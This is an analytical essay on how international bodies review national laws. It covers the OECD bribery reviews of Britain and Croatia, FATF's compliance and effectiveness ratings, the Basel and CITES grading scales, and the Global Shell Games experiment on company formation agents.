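Parliament partly fixed the law in December 2001. The government was rushing an anti-terrorism bill through after the attacks of 11 September, and added a part on bribery. That part extended the old offences to officials with no connection to the United Kingdom and let British courts try British nationals and companies for bribes paid abroad. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords would have added words close to the treaty's definition of an official, but its supporters withdrew it when the Attorney-General assured them that the bill already covered every category.

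The Working Group then reviewed the law a second time, in a *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation* known as Phase 1bis. It concluded that British law "now addresses the requirements" of the Convention but that some uncertainty remained. Three overlapping offences still described the bribe in three different ways, and the 1906 Act still did not mention benefits to third parties. The Working Group recommended one comprehensive statute.

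That statute took seven more years, and a draft Corruption Bill never became law. The Working Group published its next full evaluation in March 2005. The Corner House's *Backgrounder to OECD evaluation of UK's record on combating bribery*, a campaign group's summary, listed the continued lack of comprehensive legislation first among its findings. The Serious Fraud Office then dropped its investigation of alleged bribery by the arms company BAE Systems in the Al Yamamah deal with Saudi Arabia. The Working Group ordered an extra review in response. The decision, quoted in UNICORN's *Select Committee on International Development Written Evidence*, names the missing law, company liability and the BAE case as its subjects.

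In October 2008, the OECD (2008) announced that the Working Group was "disappointed and seriously concerned" and that defects in British law had hindered investigations. Britain had won its first foreign bribery conviction only the month before, under the old offences, so those offences could be used to convict an individual. But Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery in the ten years since ratification, as Dawn's *UK slammed over laws to curb bribery* (2008) reported.

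The Bribery Act 2010 replaced the old offences, created a separate crime of bribing a foreign public official, and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery by people acting for them. The OECD's *Monitoring and evaluation* lists a third Phase 1 review, also in 2010.

The reviews shaped what Parliament did. Britain at first said that its law was sufficient, but the 2001 amendments dealt with the reviewers' main objections from 1999, including by letting tax officials pass information to prosecutors. The reviewers also kept calling for a full statute, in five reports between 1999 and 2008.

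Other factors also contributed to the reform. The Law Commission had recommended a new statute before any foreign examiner looked at the old one, and in *Mixed messages on fighting foreign bribery, says TI report* (2008), Transparency International expected a further Law Commission report to give Parliament the chance to act. Parliament made the 2001 fix in a bill prompted by the terrorist attacks. The BAE affair angered other governments, according to Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008). The UK government's *Bribery Act 2010 post-legislative scrutiny memorandum* mentioned the "fragmented and largely antiquated" state of the old law, Britain's international standing, and peer reviews by the United Nations and the Council of Europe as well as the OECD. Most plausibly, the Working Group determined much of what the new law had to contain and made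 delay embarrassing, while domestic events determined when Parliament acted.

### Croatia, 2023

Countries now face a legal check before joining. Before Croatia joined the Working Group on 30 October 2023, the OECD's secretariat assessed its laws against some of the Convention's key requirements. Croatia's Ministry of Justice and Public Administration reported that the government amended the criminal code, the company liability act and the corporate tax act to make them comply. The Phase 1 report followed on 6 December 2023.

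With the obvious gaps already closed, the Working Group found that Croatian law "largely conforms" to the Convention. It identified one plain conflict. Croatia treated handling a bribe's proceeds as money laundering only if the bribery was also a crime where it took place, but under the Convention the place must not matter. The Working Group recommended that Croatia repeal this condition.

It left most of its other doubts for Phase 2. For example, the definition of a foreign official looked autonomous, but Croatia had supplied no case law to support that reading. It was also unclear how the rules on territory and nationality applied to companies.

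The report did not list the problem with foreign legislators among its specific issues, although it contained the evidence. Croatia has a separate offence, article 339, for buying a legislator's vote, and it had told the reviewers that voting is not an "official act" under the main offence, article 294. The reviewers did notice that a conviction under article 294 bars a company from public contracts, while one under article 339 does not. They reported the doubt about legislators' other acts a year later, after Phase 2, so a careful reading of each element can evidently miss a gap between two offences.

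### A short, broad law against a detailed one with a hole

In a hypothetical case, country A punishes anyone who corruptly rewards a person in public office, at home or abroad, and leaves the details to its judges. Country B copies Article 1 in detail but omits the words "or for a third party". A construction firm wins a contract by paying a foreign minister's political party.

In country B, the prosecutor has to prove that the minister personally gained something. This extra element means the law fails the test in the Commentaries. The statute's detail adds to the problem, because a judge may infer that a parliament which listed everything else deliberately left out cases where the minister gained nothing personally. The Working Group had a similar worry about the 1906 Act, whose list of domestic officials made the omission of foreign officials more noticeable.

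A court in country A could rule either way on whether paying the party rewards the minister. Until a court rules, it remains undecided whether the law passes the review. The Working Group reached roughly this conclusion about British law in 1999.

Country A's law has no definite gap, but it may be unclear even in ordinary cases, such as whether a cash payment was made "corruptly", and a defendant can complain that nobody could have known what the law prohibited. Country B's law clearly covers cash bribes, and one amendment would close its gap, but until then a briber's lawyers can find the gap and use it with confidence. A reviewer who can only answer yes or no will get one of these laws wrong. A third answer, "undetermined", fits country A if the reviewer also requests case law and sets a date for a second review.

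### Does equivalence excuse gaps?

One objection is that "undetermined" easily comes to be treated as "good enough", and Britain is the best evidence for it. The Working Group accepted after the 2001 amendments that British law addressed the Convention's requirements, but in 2008 it complained that deficiencies in the same body of law had hindered investigations. A government that wants to avoid legislating can always say that its courts would probably read the old law generously. Kuehl would limit this freedom by having countries adopt uniform statutes modelled on the American Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977.

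Yet judging laws by how closely they match the treaty's wording would reward countries for copying it. Croatia's article 294 covers acts "within or beyond the limits" of an official's authority, almost the treaty's own phrase, but the OECD reported in Phase 2 that Croatia had not yet prosecuted payments for acts outside an official's competence as bribery. The American model also had gaps. According to Kuehl, Congress had to amend it in 1998 to cover payments for any "improper advantage" and to reach foreign persons, and there were few prosecutions in its early years because its language was unclear.

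In practice the Working Group has mixed the two approaches. In its second review of Britain, it wrote that national definitions of a foreign official should follow the treaty's "as closely as possible", because countries' own definitions would make it harder to apply the Convention in the same way everywhere. This is hard to reconcile with the freedom of wording in the Commentaries, but it is a sensible compromise. There is little reason for each country to write its own definition of a foreign official, since the definition depends very little on legal traditions. Those traditions matter much more for the liability of companies and the prosecution of citizens for offences committed abroad, where a clause copied from the treaty might not work at all.

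## How legal gaps become a rating: the money laundering evaluations

When the OECD Working Group finds a gap in a bribery law, it describes the gap and recommends how to fix it. FATF does this too, but it also grades each country on all 40 of its Recommendations. For each Recommendation, its assessors have to turn large and small gaps into a single grade.

### From criteria to ratings

The Methodology (FATF, 2022), a manual for assessors, divides each Recommendation into numbered criteria that assessors check separately. If a criterion has sub-items, they check each one before marking the whole criterion "met", "mostly met", "partly met" or "not met". They then choose a rating for the Recommendation based on these marks.

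| Rating | Shortcomings in the country's rules |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Only minor ones |
| Partially compliant | Moderate ones |
| Non-compliant | Major ones |

In exceptional cases they can also write "not applicable", if a requirement has no bearing on a country because of how its economy, law or institutions work.

FATF tells assessors to consider both how many criteria a country meets and how important each one is in that country. It gives no formula for turning the marks into a rating. The numbering of the criteria does not indicate their importance.

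These grading rules appear in the February 2024 edition of the manual, and the October 2025 edition changes only their numbering and punctuation. FATF amended the manual again in October 2026, so that edition is the place to start when checking a current evaluation.

Like the Working Group, FATF lets countries use their own legal techniques. Assessors classify a business by what it does, whatever its label in national law, so a firm that takes deposits counts as a financial institution even if it is licensed as something else. They also count rules made above or below the national level. For a member of the European Union, they read EU and national rules together and look for gaps in the combination. FATF asks the assessing bodies to agree on standard wording for the shared EU rules, so that different teams describe the same regulation in the same way.

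### Which rules count

In a FATF evaluation, the country has to show that it complies. At the OPCW, by contrast, a state that stays silent generally keeps its earlier status. FATF is also stricter than the Working Group was in 1999, when it left open whether Britain complied. A FATF assessor with the same doubt should count it against the country.

FATF relaxes this on at least one point. Its standards treat cryptocurrencies and similar "virtual assets" as property, but many older laws define property without mentioning them. Such a law still meets the standard if nothing in its text or in case law would exclude virtual assets. Without this exception, many countries would have had to amend laws whose general wording was already broad enough to cover them.

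Assessors next check what kind of legal text contains the rule. FATF requires countries to set out three basic duties of financial institutions in law: checking who their customers are (Recommendation 10), keeping records (Recommendation 11) and reporting suspicious transactions (Recommendation 20). "Law" here means legislation that a parliament has passed, or an equivalent under the country's constitution, and can include court decisions that bind the whole country. For the details of these duties, and for most other duties on businesses, FATF also accepts "enforceable means", its term for binding rules below statute that carry sanctions.

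Whether a document qualifies as enforceable means depends on its contents more than its title. A central bank circular or a document called a guideline can qualify if a competent authority issued or approved it, it states clear requirements, and a firm that ignores them faces a real penalty. Under FATF's note on the subject, "shall" and "must" are mandatory, and "should" may be if the regulator and the firms can both show that they treat the instruction as a requirement and carry it out. Phrases such as "firms are encouraged to" are unlikely to qualify.

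Voluntary codes and supervisors' non-binding advice don't count towards technical compliance, even if every bank in the country follows them. Assessors may consider both when they judge effectiveness, which FATF rates separately. A supervisor can't enforce a voluntary code when a bank stops following it, and the bank most useful to launderers may never have signed it.

The technical grade also covers penalties. Assessors check whether the law provides a wide enough range for the punishment to fit the breach, from a written warning or a fine to the loss of a licence. The effectiveness rating covers whether supervisors impose these penalties. For the technical grade, assessors also check that the necessary institutions exist and have the powers they need, so even a good statute does not earn full marks if it relies on an agency that has not been set up.

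Finally, the measure must be in force and effect by the end of the assessors' visit to the country. If the visit ends on 10 June, a law that parliament passed in May but that takes effect on 1 July adds nothing to the rating. The report may mention bills and other proposals, but assessors must ignore them when they draw conclusions and choose ratings.

The stalled drafts in the chemical weapons record are a good argument for this rule, since credit for drafts would have made most of the countries without a law look nearly done. However, the rule also means that a report can be out of date by the time FATF publishes it, and that a country that legislates a week too late has to seek a re-rating afterwards.

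The United States shows how the deadline works when a government loosens its rules on company ownership. The Corporate Transparency Act required companies to disclose their real owners to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the requirement took effect in January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of American and foreign entities. FinCEN exempted the American entities through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

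The assessors for the newest evaluation, FATF (2026), visited the United States in March 2026. The 2021 statute was still law and the permanent exemption was five months away, but the interim rule had already narrowed the duty. FATF's rule required the assessors to judge the duty in force that month. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) names corporate transparency as one of the weaknesses the evaluation found.

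### How much a gap matters

Before assessors can say whether a gap is minor or major, they need to know where criminals are likely to move money in the country. They start from the government's assessment of its risks, but FATF warns them not to accept it uncritically. If they and the government cannot agree, the assessors use their own view and must explain the difference in the report.

They then classify the country's banks and other financial firms, its cryptocurrency businesses, and professions such as law and accountancy as "highly important", "moderately important" or "less important" sectors. They consider each sector's size, the kind of clients it has, and how much of its business crosses borders or is done in cash. The report must give these weights and the reasons for them.

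The same legal gap can affect two countries' ratings differently. Suppose both countries exempt casinos from checking their customers' identity, but one has a large casino industry that attracts wealthy foreign gamblers and the other has only two small casinos. The assessors could give both countries the same mark on the relevant criterion. But the gap may be major in the first country, and FATF expressly allows a single deficiency to justify a rating of non-compliant even if the country meets the other criteria. In the second country it might be minor, because a gap that affects a low-risk or little-used activity may hardly change the rating.

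A country can also deliberately leave a low-risk activity out of its law. FATF permits this for some of the duties on businesses if the government can show assessors the evidence and analysis behind its decision. An exemption that FATF allows may therefore look the same in the law as a gap that it penalises, because the difference is whether anyone studied the risk before the activity was left out.

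Risk affects how much a gap counts. FATF also accepts that weak courts or political instability may explain why a country does badly, and it wants the report to mention them, but it does not let assessors lower the standard because of them.

Weighting makes the ratings harder to compare. Two countries rated largely compliant on the same Recommendation can have quite different laws, and identical laws can get different ratings. A reader who wants to know what a law contains has to read the analysis of each criterion. Giving every criterion equal weight would avoid this problem, but a legal gap affecting small casinos would then lower a country's rating as much as one affecting large casinos.

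### How one omission produced three failing grades

FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States shows how assessors apply the criteria to a gap in national law to reach a rating. It rated the country non-compliant on Recommendation 22, which extends the duties of banks to certain other businesses and professions: casinos, estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, lawyers, notaries, accountants, and firms that set up companies and trusts. Criminals use these businesses to turn cash into property or to hold a bank account in a company's name instead of their own.

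Recommendation 22 has five criteria. The first requires these businesses to check their customers in certain situations, for example when a lawyer helps a client buy a building or create a company. The other four require them to keep records, take extra care with politicians and other prominent officials, consider the risks of new technology, and follow set rules if they rely on somebody else's checks.

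American law imposed substantial duties of this kind on casinos and narrower ones on dealers in precious metals and stones. It did not require lawyers, accountants, estate agents or company formation agents to carry out the customer checks in the first criterion, although they had to report large cash payments. The other criteria largely build on those checks. A profession that need not identify its customers is unlikely to be required to look for politicians among them or to follow rules about relying on another firm's checks. These professions were also large and much involved in property sales and company formation, so the gap affected a good deal of risky business, and the lowest rating was hard to avoid.

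The same omission lowered other grades. Recommendation 23 requires the same businesses to report suspicious transactions and have internal controls, and Recommendation 28 requires somebody to supervise them. FATF rated the United States non-compliant on both.

A single deficiency can undermine compliance with several Recommendations, which FATF calls a "cascading effect." FATF tells assessors to reflect the deficiency in the rating of each Recommendation and to state in the report that the cause is the same. A poor national risk assessment can affect even more ratings, because many other measures depend on knowing where the risks are.

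FATF also limits how far a gap in one area can lower ratings in others. Assessors consider gaps in the rules for non-financial professions only under Recommendations 22, 23 and 28 and parts of 6 and 7, which deal with freezing the assets of terrorists and of people involved in weapons proliferation. The omission of American lawyers therefore did not also lower the rating on customer checks by banks. Gaps in the rules on financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction should not affect other ratings at all.

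A country can be marked down three times for one omission. Each rating is still accurate, because lawyers who have no duty to check clients, no duty to report suspicions and no supervisor create three separate weaknesses. The ratings mislead only when someone adds them up, because three non-compliant ratings look like three legal problems, though a single well-drafted statute might solve them all.

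The totals can also mislead in the other direction. In 2024 FATF raised the United States from non-compliant to largely compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) lists the country's ratings after that change as 9 compliant, 23 largely compliant, 5 partially compliant and 3 non-compliant (Recommendations 22, 23 and 28).

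The United States had one of the top two ratings on 32 of the 40 Recommendations. Belgium, which FATF evaluated the next year, had 33, according to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), but FATF rated Belgium under the newer manual, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) concludes that the Belgian system is largely aligned with the Recommendations on paper. The totals are close even though EU law obliges Belgium to regulate lawyers, accountants and estate agents, professions that American law had largely left out. FATF weighs the criteria within a Recommendation, but a count of Recommendations treats all 40 as equal.

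The omission remains ten years after the 2016 evaluation. PYMNTS again lists the regulation of non-financial professionals among the vulnerabilities in the American system.

### Nine criteria out of ten

An invented law makes it easier to see why FATF relies on judgement where it could have used arithmetic. Suppose a country has a statute on customer checks, and a reviewer assesses it against ten criteria. Does the law:

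1. ban anonymous accounts
2. require firms to identify each customer
3. require them to verify the identity from reliable documents
4. require them to find out who really owns a company that opens an account
5. require them to ask what the account is for
6. require them to monitor transactions
7. require them to keep customer information up to date
8. require extra checks on high-risk customers
9. forbid them to do business if they cannot complete the checks
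10. apply to every kind of financial firm?

The law fully meets the first nine criteria but fails the tenth because it exempts money transfer companies, which carry nine-tenths of the money that criminals move through the country.

One reviewer rates a law by counting the criteria it misses. A law that misses none is compliant, a law that misses one is largely compliant, and a law that misses more gets a lower grade. The law under review misses one criterion, so this reviewer rates it largely compliant.

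Another reviewer averages the scores for each criterion. A criterion earns 3 points if the law meets it, 2 if the law mostly does, 1 if it partly does and 0 otherwise. The four ratings use the same scale, from 3 for compliant down to 0 for non-compliant. The law earns 27 points over ten criteria, an average of 2.7, which rounds to 3, so this reviewer rates the law compliant.

A reviewer who follows FATF's approach looks at the gap's effect. The law's nine good rules do not apply to the firms that handle most of the dirty money, so criminals can use those firms. The reviewer therefore considers the shortcoming major and rates the law non-compliant.

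| Method | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Count | One criterion missed | Largely compliant |
| Average | 27 points ÷ 10 criteria = 2.7, rounded to 3 | Compliant |
| Weighted judgement | The rules miss nine-tenths of the risk | Non-compliant |

FATF defines a country as compliant only if it has no shortcomings, but the average gives the top grade to a country that has some. Reserving that grade for a perfect score would easily fix this. The larger problem is that the average treats the criteria as independent, so credit on nine of them can make up for failure on the tenth.

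Giving the tenth criterion more weight doesn't work well either. If it carries a share *w* of the total weight, the law scores 3 × (1 − *w*). For that score to round down to 0, as it should, it has to be below 0.5, so *w* has to be more than five-sixths. But then a law that applies to every financial firm and requires nothing of them, which meets only the tenth criterion, scores 3 × *w*. That is more than 2.5, so it rounds up to 3, and the law is rated compliant.

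Multiplying the rules' score by the share of risk they cover describes the situation better. The nine rules score 3 where they apply, but they cover only one-tenth of the risk, so the law scores 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which rounds to non-compliant. The empty law scores 0 whatever share of firms it covers. If the exempted business were a savings scheme for schoolchildren that carried 1 per cent of the risk, the law would score 3 × 0.99 = 2.97. FATF would probably rate that law largely compliant rather than compliant, because a minor shortcoming remains.

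A formula like this would be hard to use in a real evaluation. Nobody knows what share of a country's dirty money passes through its money transfer companies, so a figure such as 0.1 would be a guess. The criteria also depend on each other in different ways. If the law failed the fifth criterion instead, firms would not ask what an account is for, but the other checks would still work, and a simple deduction would be about right. Assessors have to work out whether each gap weakens the other checks, and they cannot do that with a fixed set of weights.

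The drawback is that a rating depends on an argument that another team could dispute. If the money transfer companies carried half the risk, for example, one team might call the gap moderate and another major. In a good report, the team therefore states which gap decided the rating and why, so that the country and other readers can challenge the reasoning.

### Scales for banking rules and wildlife laws

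Other regimes use less judgement, or a different kind, to grade national rules. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for the capital and liquid assets of international banks. Its standards, like FATF's, are not a treaty, but its members promise to write them into national rules. The Committee's assessors compare those rules with the standards and grade them compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

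The Basel ratings have names similar to FATF's, but Basel assessors can often measure the effect of a gap. If a national rule lets banks hold less capital against a certain type of loan than the Basel standard requires, the assessors can use data from the country's banks to estimate how far the rule raises their reported capital ratios. They also consider whether the gap could threaten financial stability or give the country's banks an unfair advantage, and whether its effect is likely to grow. Stricter national rules in one area do not compensate for weaker ones in another.

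A few large gaps can decide the overall grade here too. In 2014 the Committee's assessors found eight of the 14 components of the European Union's capital rules compliant and four largely compliant, but they graded the rules as a whole materially non-compliant because of the other two. One of those two allowed banks to hold no capital against a particular risk on derivatives contracts with many of their corporate clients.

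CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, has a much simpler scale. Its secretariat checks whether national law does four things: designate authorities to manage the treaty and give scientific advice, prohibit trade that violates the treaty, punish such trade, and allow the animals, plants or products involved to be confiscated. A country goes into Category 1 if its legislation generally meets all four requirements, Category 2 if it generally meets only some, and Category 3 if it generally meets none.

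This scale is close to the OPCW's division into all, some and none, and it has the same weakness of an overly broad middle category. Category 2 includes both a country that does everything except provide for confiscation and a country that has named its authorities and done little else. But a small secretariat can apply the scale to more than 180 parties, and a government can see at once what it has to add to reach Category 1.

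The hypothetical law on customer checks would be rated differently under these systems. A scale like that of CITES would place it in the middle category, along with a law that met one criterion out of ten. Basel assessors would base their grade on how much money the exempted firms handled. They might be able to get that figure, because banks report their capital to supervisors. Money launderers don't disclose their figures, so FATF's assessors have to rely on judgement.

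## Laws that pass review and are little used

FATF's technical grades don't show whether anyone follows or enforces a country's rules. Since 2013 FATF has graded effectiveness separately, meaning how far a country achieves the standard's intended results in practice.

Assessors already considered practice under the 2004 manual, but they gave each Recommendation a single rating that also reflected any evidence of poor enforcement, so a low rating could mean a bad law or a decent law that nobody used. The campaign group Global Witness criticised how FATF measured effectiveness in June 2012, according to the Charity & Security Network. The following February, FATF (2013) announced a method for assessing both whether a country complied sufficiently with the standards and whether its system was working.

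### Eleven outcomes

The effectiveness half of an evaluation covers 11 "Immediate Outcomes". Each describes a result, such as authorities confiscating the proceeds of crime or criminals being unable to hide behind companies. Assessors give each outcome one of four ratings, and FATF treats the top two as satisfactory.

| Rating | The country achieves the outcome | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|
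| High | To a very large extent | Minor |
| Substantial | To a large extent | Moderate |
| Moderate | To some extent | Major |
| Low | Not at all, or negligibly | Fundamental |

Immediate Outcome 7 is that the authorities investigate money laundering, prosecute the offenders and punish them adequately. The 2013 manual divides it into five "core issues":

- how well the authorities identify and investigate possible cases
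- whether the cases they pursue match the country's main risks
- whether they prosecute different types of laundering and win convictions
- whether the sentences are effective, proportionate and dissuasive
- what else they do when they have a good reason for failing to get a conviction.

Suppose a country's main criminal business is cocaine smuggling, and specialist firms launder the profits for a fee. The courts convict 200 people of laundering every year, but all are street dealers who put their own takings through a relative's bank account. The assessors would see the 200 convictions in the statistics, then read case files and question prosecutors to find out who the defendants were. The country might do fairly well on the first core issue. It would do badly on the second, because nobody is pursuing the firms that handle the large sums, and on the third, because every case is of the same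 simple type. No formula combines the five findings, so the assessors must decide how much the missing cases matter. They would probably choose "moderate" or "low".

In a sample of 59 evaluations, FATF (2022) found that the most common investigations concerned self-laundering, in which the person who committed the original crime also hides the money. Fewer than a third of the FATF members in the sample investigated money laundering in line with their risks, and none of the countries that belonged only to a regional body did. FATF changed its manual for the evaluations that began in 2024, so a country can no longer expect a better rating for listing minor self-laundering cases.

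### The gap in 2022

The sample came from a stocktake of the 120 jurisdictions, out of 205, that evaluators had assessed by then. The stocktake found that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. The figure for effectiveness was 21 per cent.

| | Satisfactory technical ratings | Satisfactory effectiveness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
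| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

These figures are average shares of ratings, although FATF's summary refers to 76 per cent "of countries". Averaging the results for the separate outcomes gives almost exactly the effectiveness figures in the table. On average, a country had satisfactory ratings on about 30 of the 40 Recommendations and two of the 11 outcomes.

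The rise from 36 to 76 per cent overstates how much the laws improved. In the earlier round, evaluators assessed 176 jurisdictions against an older set of Recommendations, and their ratings covered both law and practice. Some of the rise probably comes from removing practice from the ratings.

Comparing 76 with 21 per cent is also a little unfair, because FATF updates a technical rating when a country changes its law, while the effectiveness ratings in the stocktake all date from the original evaluations. Botswana's 2017 evaluation, for example, found satisfactory rules on two of the 39 Recommendations that applied to it. By January 2023 the number was 32, according to a ratings table from FATF (2025). The same table shows no satisfactory outcomes for Botswana, but those ratings are from 2017, so they cannot show whether the new laws work.

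This delay explains only part of the gap. On Recommendation 1, which covers risk assessment, later re-ratings raised the satisfactory share from about 51 to 75 per cent. Even if re-rating had raised every other technical figure by as much, the average before re-rating would have been about 52 per cent, still more than twice the effectiveness figure. The pass mark for effectiveness is not obviously harsher either, since a country can pass while needing "moderate improvements", whereas it fails on technical compliance if its law has "moderate shortcomings".

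The size of the gap varies a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Countries with satisfactory law | Countries with satisfactory results |
|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | 82–91%, depending on the Recommendation | About half |
| Investigating and prosecuting laundering | 90–94%, depending on the Recommendation | 9% |
| Supervision | 68% for financial firms, 42% for other businesses | 10% |
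| Prevention by private firms | 81% for financial firms' customer checks | 3% |
| Company and trust ownership | 52%, averaged over two Recommendations | 9% |

Countries do best at cooperation, and they are better at answering foreign requests for legal help than at making their own. In the sample of 59 evaluations, assessors took a positive view of how countries answered requests in 61 per cent of cases, but of how they made them in only 34 per cent. An official who answers a request has a specific task and another government waiting for the result. A country can make a request only after someone there has started a difficult investigation.

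### The newest ratings

FATF keeps a separate table for evaluations under the current manual. The version that FATF (2026) updated on 26 May covers only seven countries, partly because the regional bodies adopt the current manual only after finishing their previous round. That update came before the newest evaluations of the United States, Canada and Türkiye were published. The table below counts the satisfactory ratings in FATF's table.

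| Country | Technical compliance (of 40) | Effectiveness (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |
| All seven | 261 of 280 (93%) | 43 of 77 (56%) |

Both percentages are well above those for 2022, but five of the seven countries are FATF members, so it is fairer to compare them with the members' earlier figures of 85 and 43 per cent. Seven countries are also too few to establish a trend, and the evaluators used a revised manual.

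Austria and Latvia have the same legal score, but Latvia has satisfactory results on ten outcomes and Austria on three. Malaysia has a satisfactory rating on every Recommendation but does not have satisfactory results on five outcomes.

The new manual also makes weak results among non-financial businesses easier to see. The old manual had one outcome for supervision and another for prevention by private firms, and each covered banks together with lawyers, estate agents and other non-financial businesses. The new manual combines supervision and prevention but assesses financial firms and non-financial businesses separately. Six of the seven countries have satisfactory results for financial firms, but only Singapore has them for non-financial businesses.

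### Why the laws go unused

Some laws and policies are too new to have been used much when the assessors arrive. Nearly two-thirds of the countries in FATF's sample had finished a risk assessment in the year before the visit, which left ministries and supervisors little time to act on it. FATF also criticizes many countries for taking a "tick box" approach to legislation, and some pass laws in a hurry because an evaluation or a public listing is coming.

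A lack of staff and skills is a longer-lasting problem. Nearly every country has investigators or prosecutors responsible for money laundering, but FATF found that few of them have adequate skills in financial investigation or tracing assets. Supervisors often have a reasonable range of penalties but make little effective use of it.

Much of the work also falls to private firms, which have their own reasons for avoiding it. Banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the country's risks in 72 per cent of the countries sampled, while estate agents did so in 10 per cent. Banks have compliance departments and regulators that inspect them. An estate agent who reports a buyer may lose the commission, and in many countries nobody checks whether agents report.

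Laws on company ownership have all of these problems. Every FATF member in the sample, and 93 per cent of the others, had a register of basic company information. But a register can list a company's directors without revealing who controls the company. According to most of the evaluations, penalties did not deter anyone partly because they were not applied.

### Emails to 3,700 company agents

In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested the ownership rules without relying on governments' accounts. They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Each email asked for help forming a company while keeping the owner's identity confidential. International standards called for these firms to identify the real owner, so a compliant firm would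 have asked for identity documents.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption. Other versions suggested that the customer was a corrupt official or was raising money for terrorists. Some mentioned the international rules on identification, and in some the customer offered to pay extra for secrecy.

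In 48 per cent of their replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to ask for documents, and offering extra money made them less likely to.

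An American agent who asked for nothing usually broke no national rule, because of the gap that FATF graded in 2016. British law already required agents to identify their customers. The experiment therefore found a missing law in the United States and an unused one in Britain. A reviewer could not distinguish the two from the email replies alone and would also need to read the statutes.

The emails measured only the first contact. A firm that asked for nothing in its first reply might have demanded a passport before registering the company, and many firms did not answer at all, perhaps because they were suspicious. So 48 per cent is not the share of firms that would have sold an untraceable company. The differences between the randomly varied emails are harder to dismiss, since later requests for documents would not explain why offering money changed the replies.

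### From bribery laws to bribery cases

The OECD Working Group on Bribery began reviewing law and practice separately before FATF did. According to the OECD (2022), Phase 1 checks a country's law and Phase 2 checks whether the country applies it. Phase 3 concentrates on enforcement, problems common to many members, and recommendations the country has not yet carried out. Phase 4, which began in 2016, does much the same but adapts the review to each country's weaknesses.

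During the Phase 4 visit, which lasts two to four days, the team also meets journalists and, in some countries, law enforcement officers and members of parliament. The OECD (2023) tells the team to leave out minor matters and anything that caused no trouble in earlier phases, unless new findings raise doubts. This keeps the reports short and shifts their focus from the statute to the cases.

Slovenia's Phase 4 report, adopted in March 2021, describes problems that a reading of the bribery statute would not have revealed. The Working Group criticised the country's lack of enforcement and noted escalating allegations of political interference in investigations and prosecutions. No government agency other than law enforcement had detected a case of foreign bribery. Several investigations had begun with press reports, and the Working Group was concerned about whether Slovenian journalists could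 report freely. The statute also had a flaw, since its definition of a foreign official did not fully match the Convention's.

The OECD collects figures on completed cases from its members. From February 1999, when the Convention took effect, to the end of 2020, 25 of the then 44 parties reported criminal sanctions for foreign bribery, against at least 684 people and 245 companies. Seven parties reported administrative or civil sanctions, against at least 87 people and 119 companies. At the end of 2020, 32 parties had a total of 485 open investigations, but only 13 parties had criminal proceedings under way.

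Totals like these are hard to interpret by themselves. A country with no cases may have honest exporters, few exporters, or prosecutors who don't look for bribery. Transparency International tries to correct for size by comparing each country's enforcement with its share of world exports. The 2022 edition of its *Exporting Corruption* report put only two of 47 countries, the United States and Switzerland, in the top group for active enforcement. The adjustment for exports assumes that companies from different countries are about equally likely to pay bribes for each dollar of exports, which nobody has shown.

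### Is good law necessary?

People who work on these reviews often conclude that good law is necessary for results but not sufficient. They consider it necessary because officials can punish or compel people only where the law gives them the power. The state cannot, for example, convict someone of an act that is not an offence, or confiscate a criminal's money without a legal power to do so. They consider it insufficient because a law has no effect unless somebody detects breaches and acts on them, and countries with equally good laws differ in how well they do this.

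The ratings strongly support the second claim. Austria and Latvia have the same legal score but widely different results. In the 2022 stocktake, FATF members were 12 percentage points ahead of other countries on law but 29 points ahead on effectiveness, so differences in legal grades are unlikely to explain most of the difference in results. Legal defects that the reviewers missed or underrated are also unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on laundering prosecutions, where at least 90 per cent of countries had satisfactory law but 9 per cent had satisfactory results. Poor results may still reveal such defects in some cases, as with Britain's old bribery law.

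The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) accepts that a country's circumstances may make it more or less effective than one would expect from its laws. FATF's manual allows assessors to find some effectiveness despite weak law, for example because the risks are low or the country uses measures that the FATF Recommendations do not require. Assessors must explain such a finding in detail.

In the 2026 table, Serbia is rated only "partially compliant" for its confiscation law and for investigators' powers, but its results on both confiscation and laundering cases are "substantial". Latvia has the highest rating for preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, although its rules on trusts are only partially compliant. Malaysia has satisfactory rules on both companies and trusts but only moderate results in preventing their misuse.

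These cases show that a country can get satisfactory results without a satisfactory legal grade, but not that it can do without law. Serbia's confiscation law has moderate shortcomings, but its courts can use the parts that work. The cases are consistent with a narrower claim, that officials need a legal basis for whatever they force people to do and that a gap in the law matters to the extent that it stops them. This claim applies less to prevention, since a bank may check its customers because its foreign head office requires it.

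### Can anyone measure effectiveness?

Critics object that effectiveness ratings rest on personal judgement and poor data. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday made this case in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), arguing that the evaluations do little to show how well the controls achieve their goals. A rising count of prosecutions could mean better policing or more crime, because it measures what officials do rather than how much money criminals launder.

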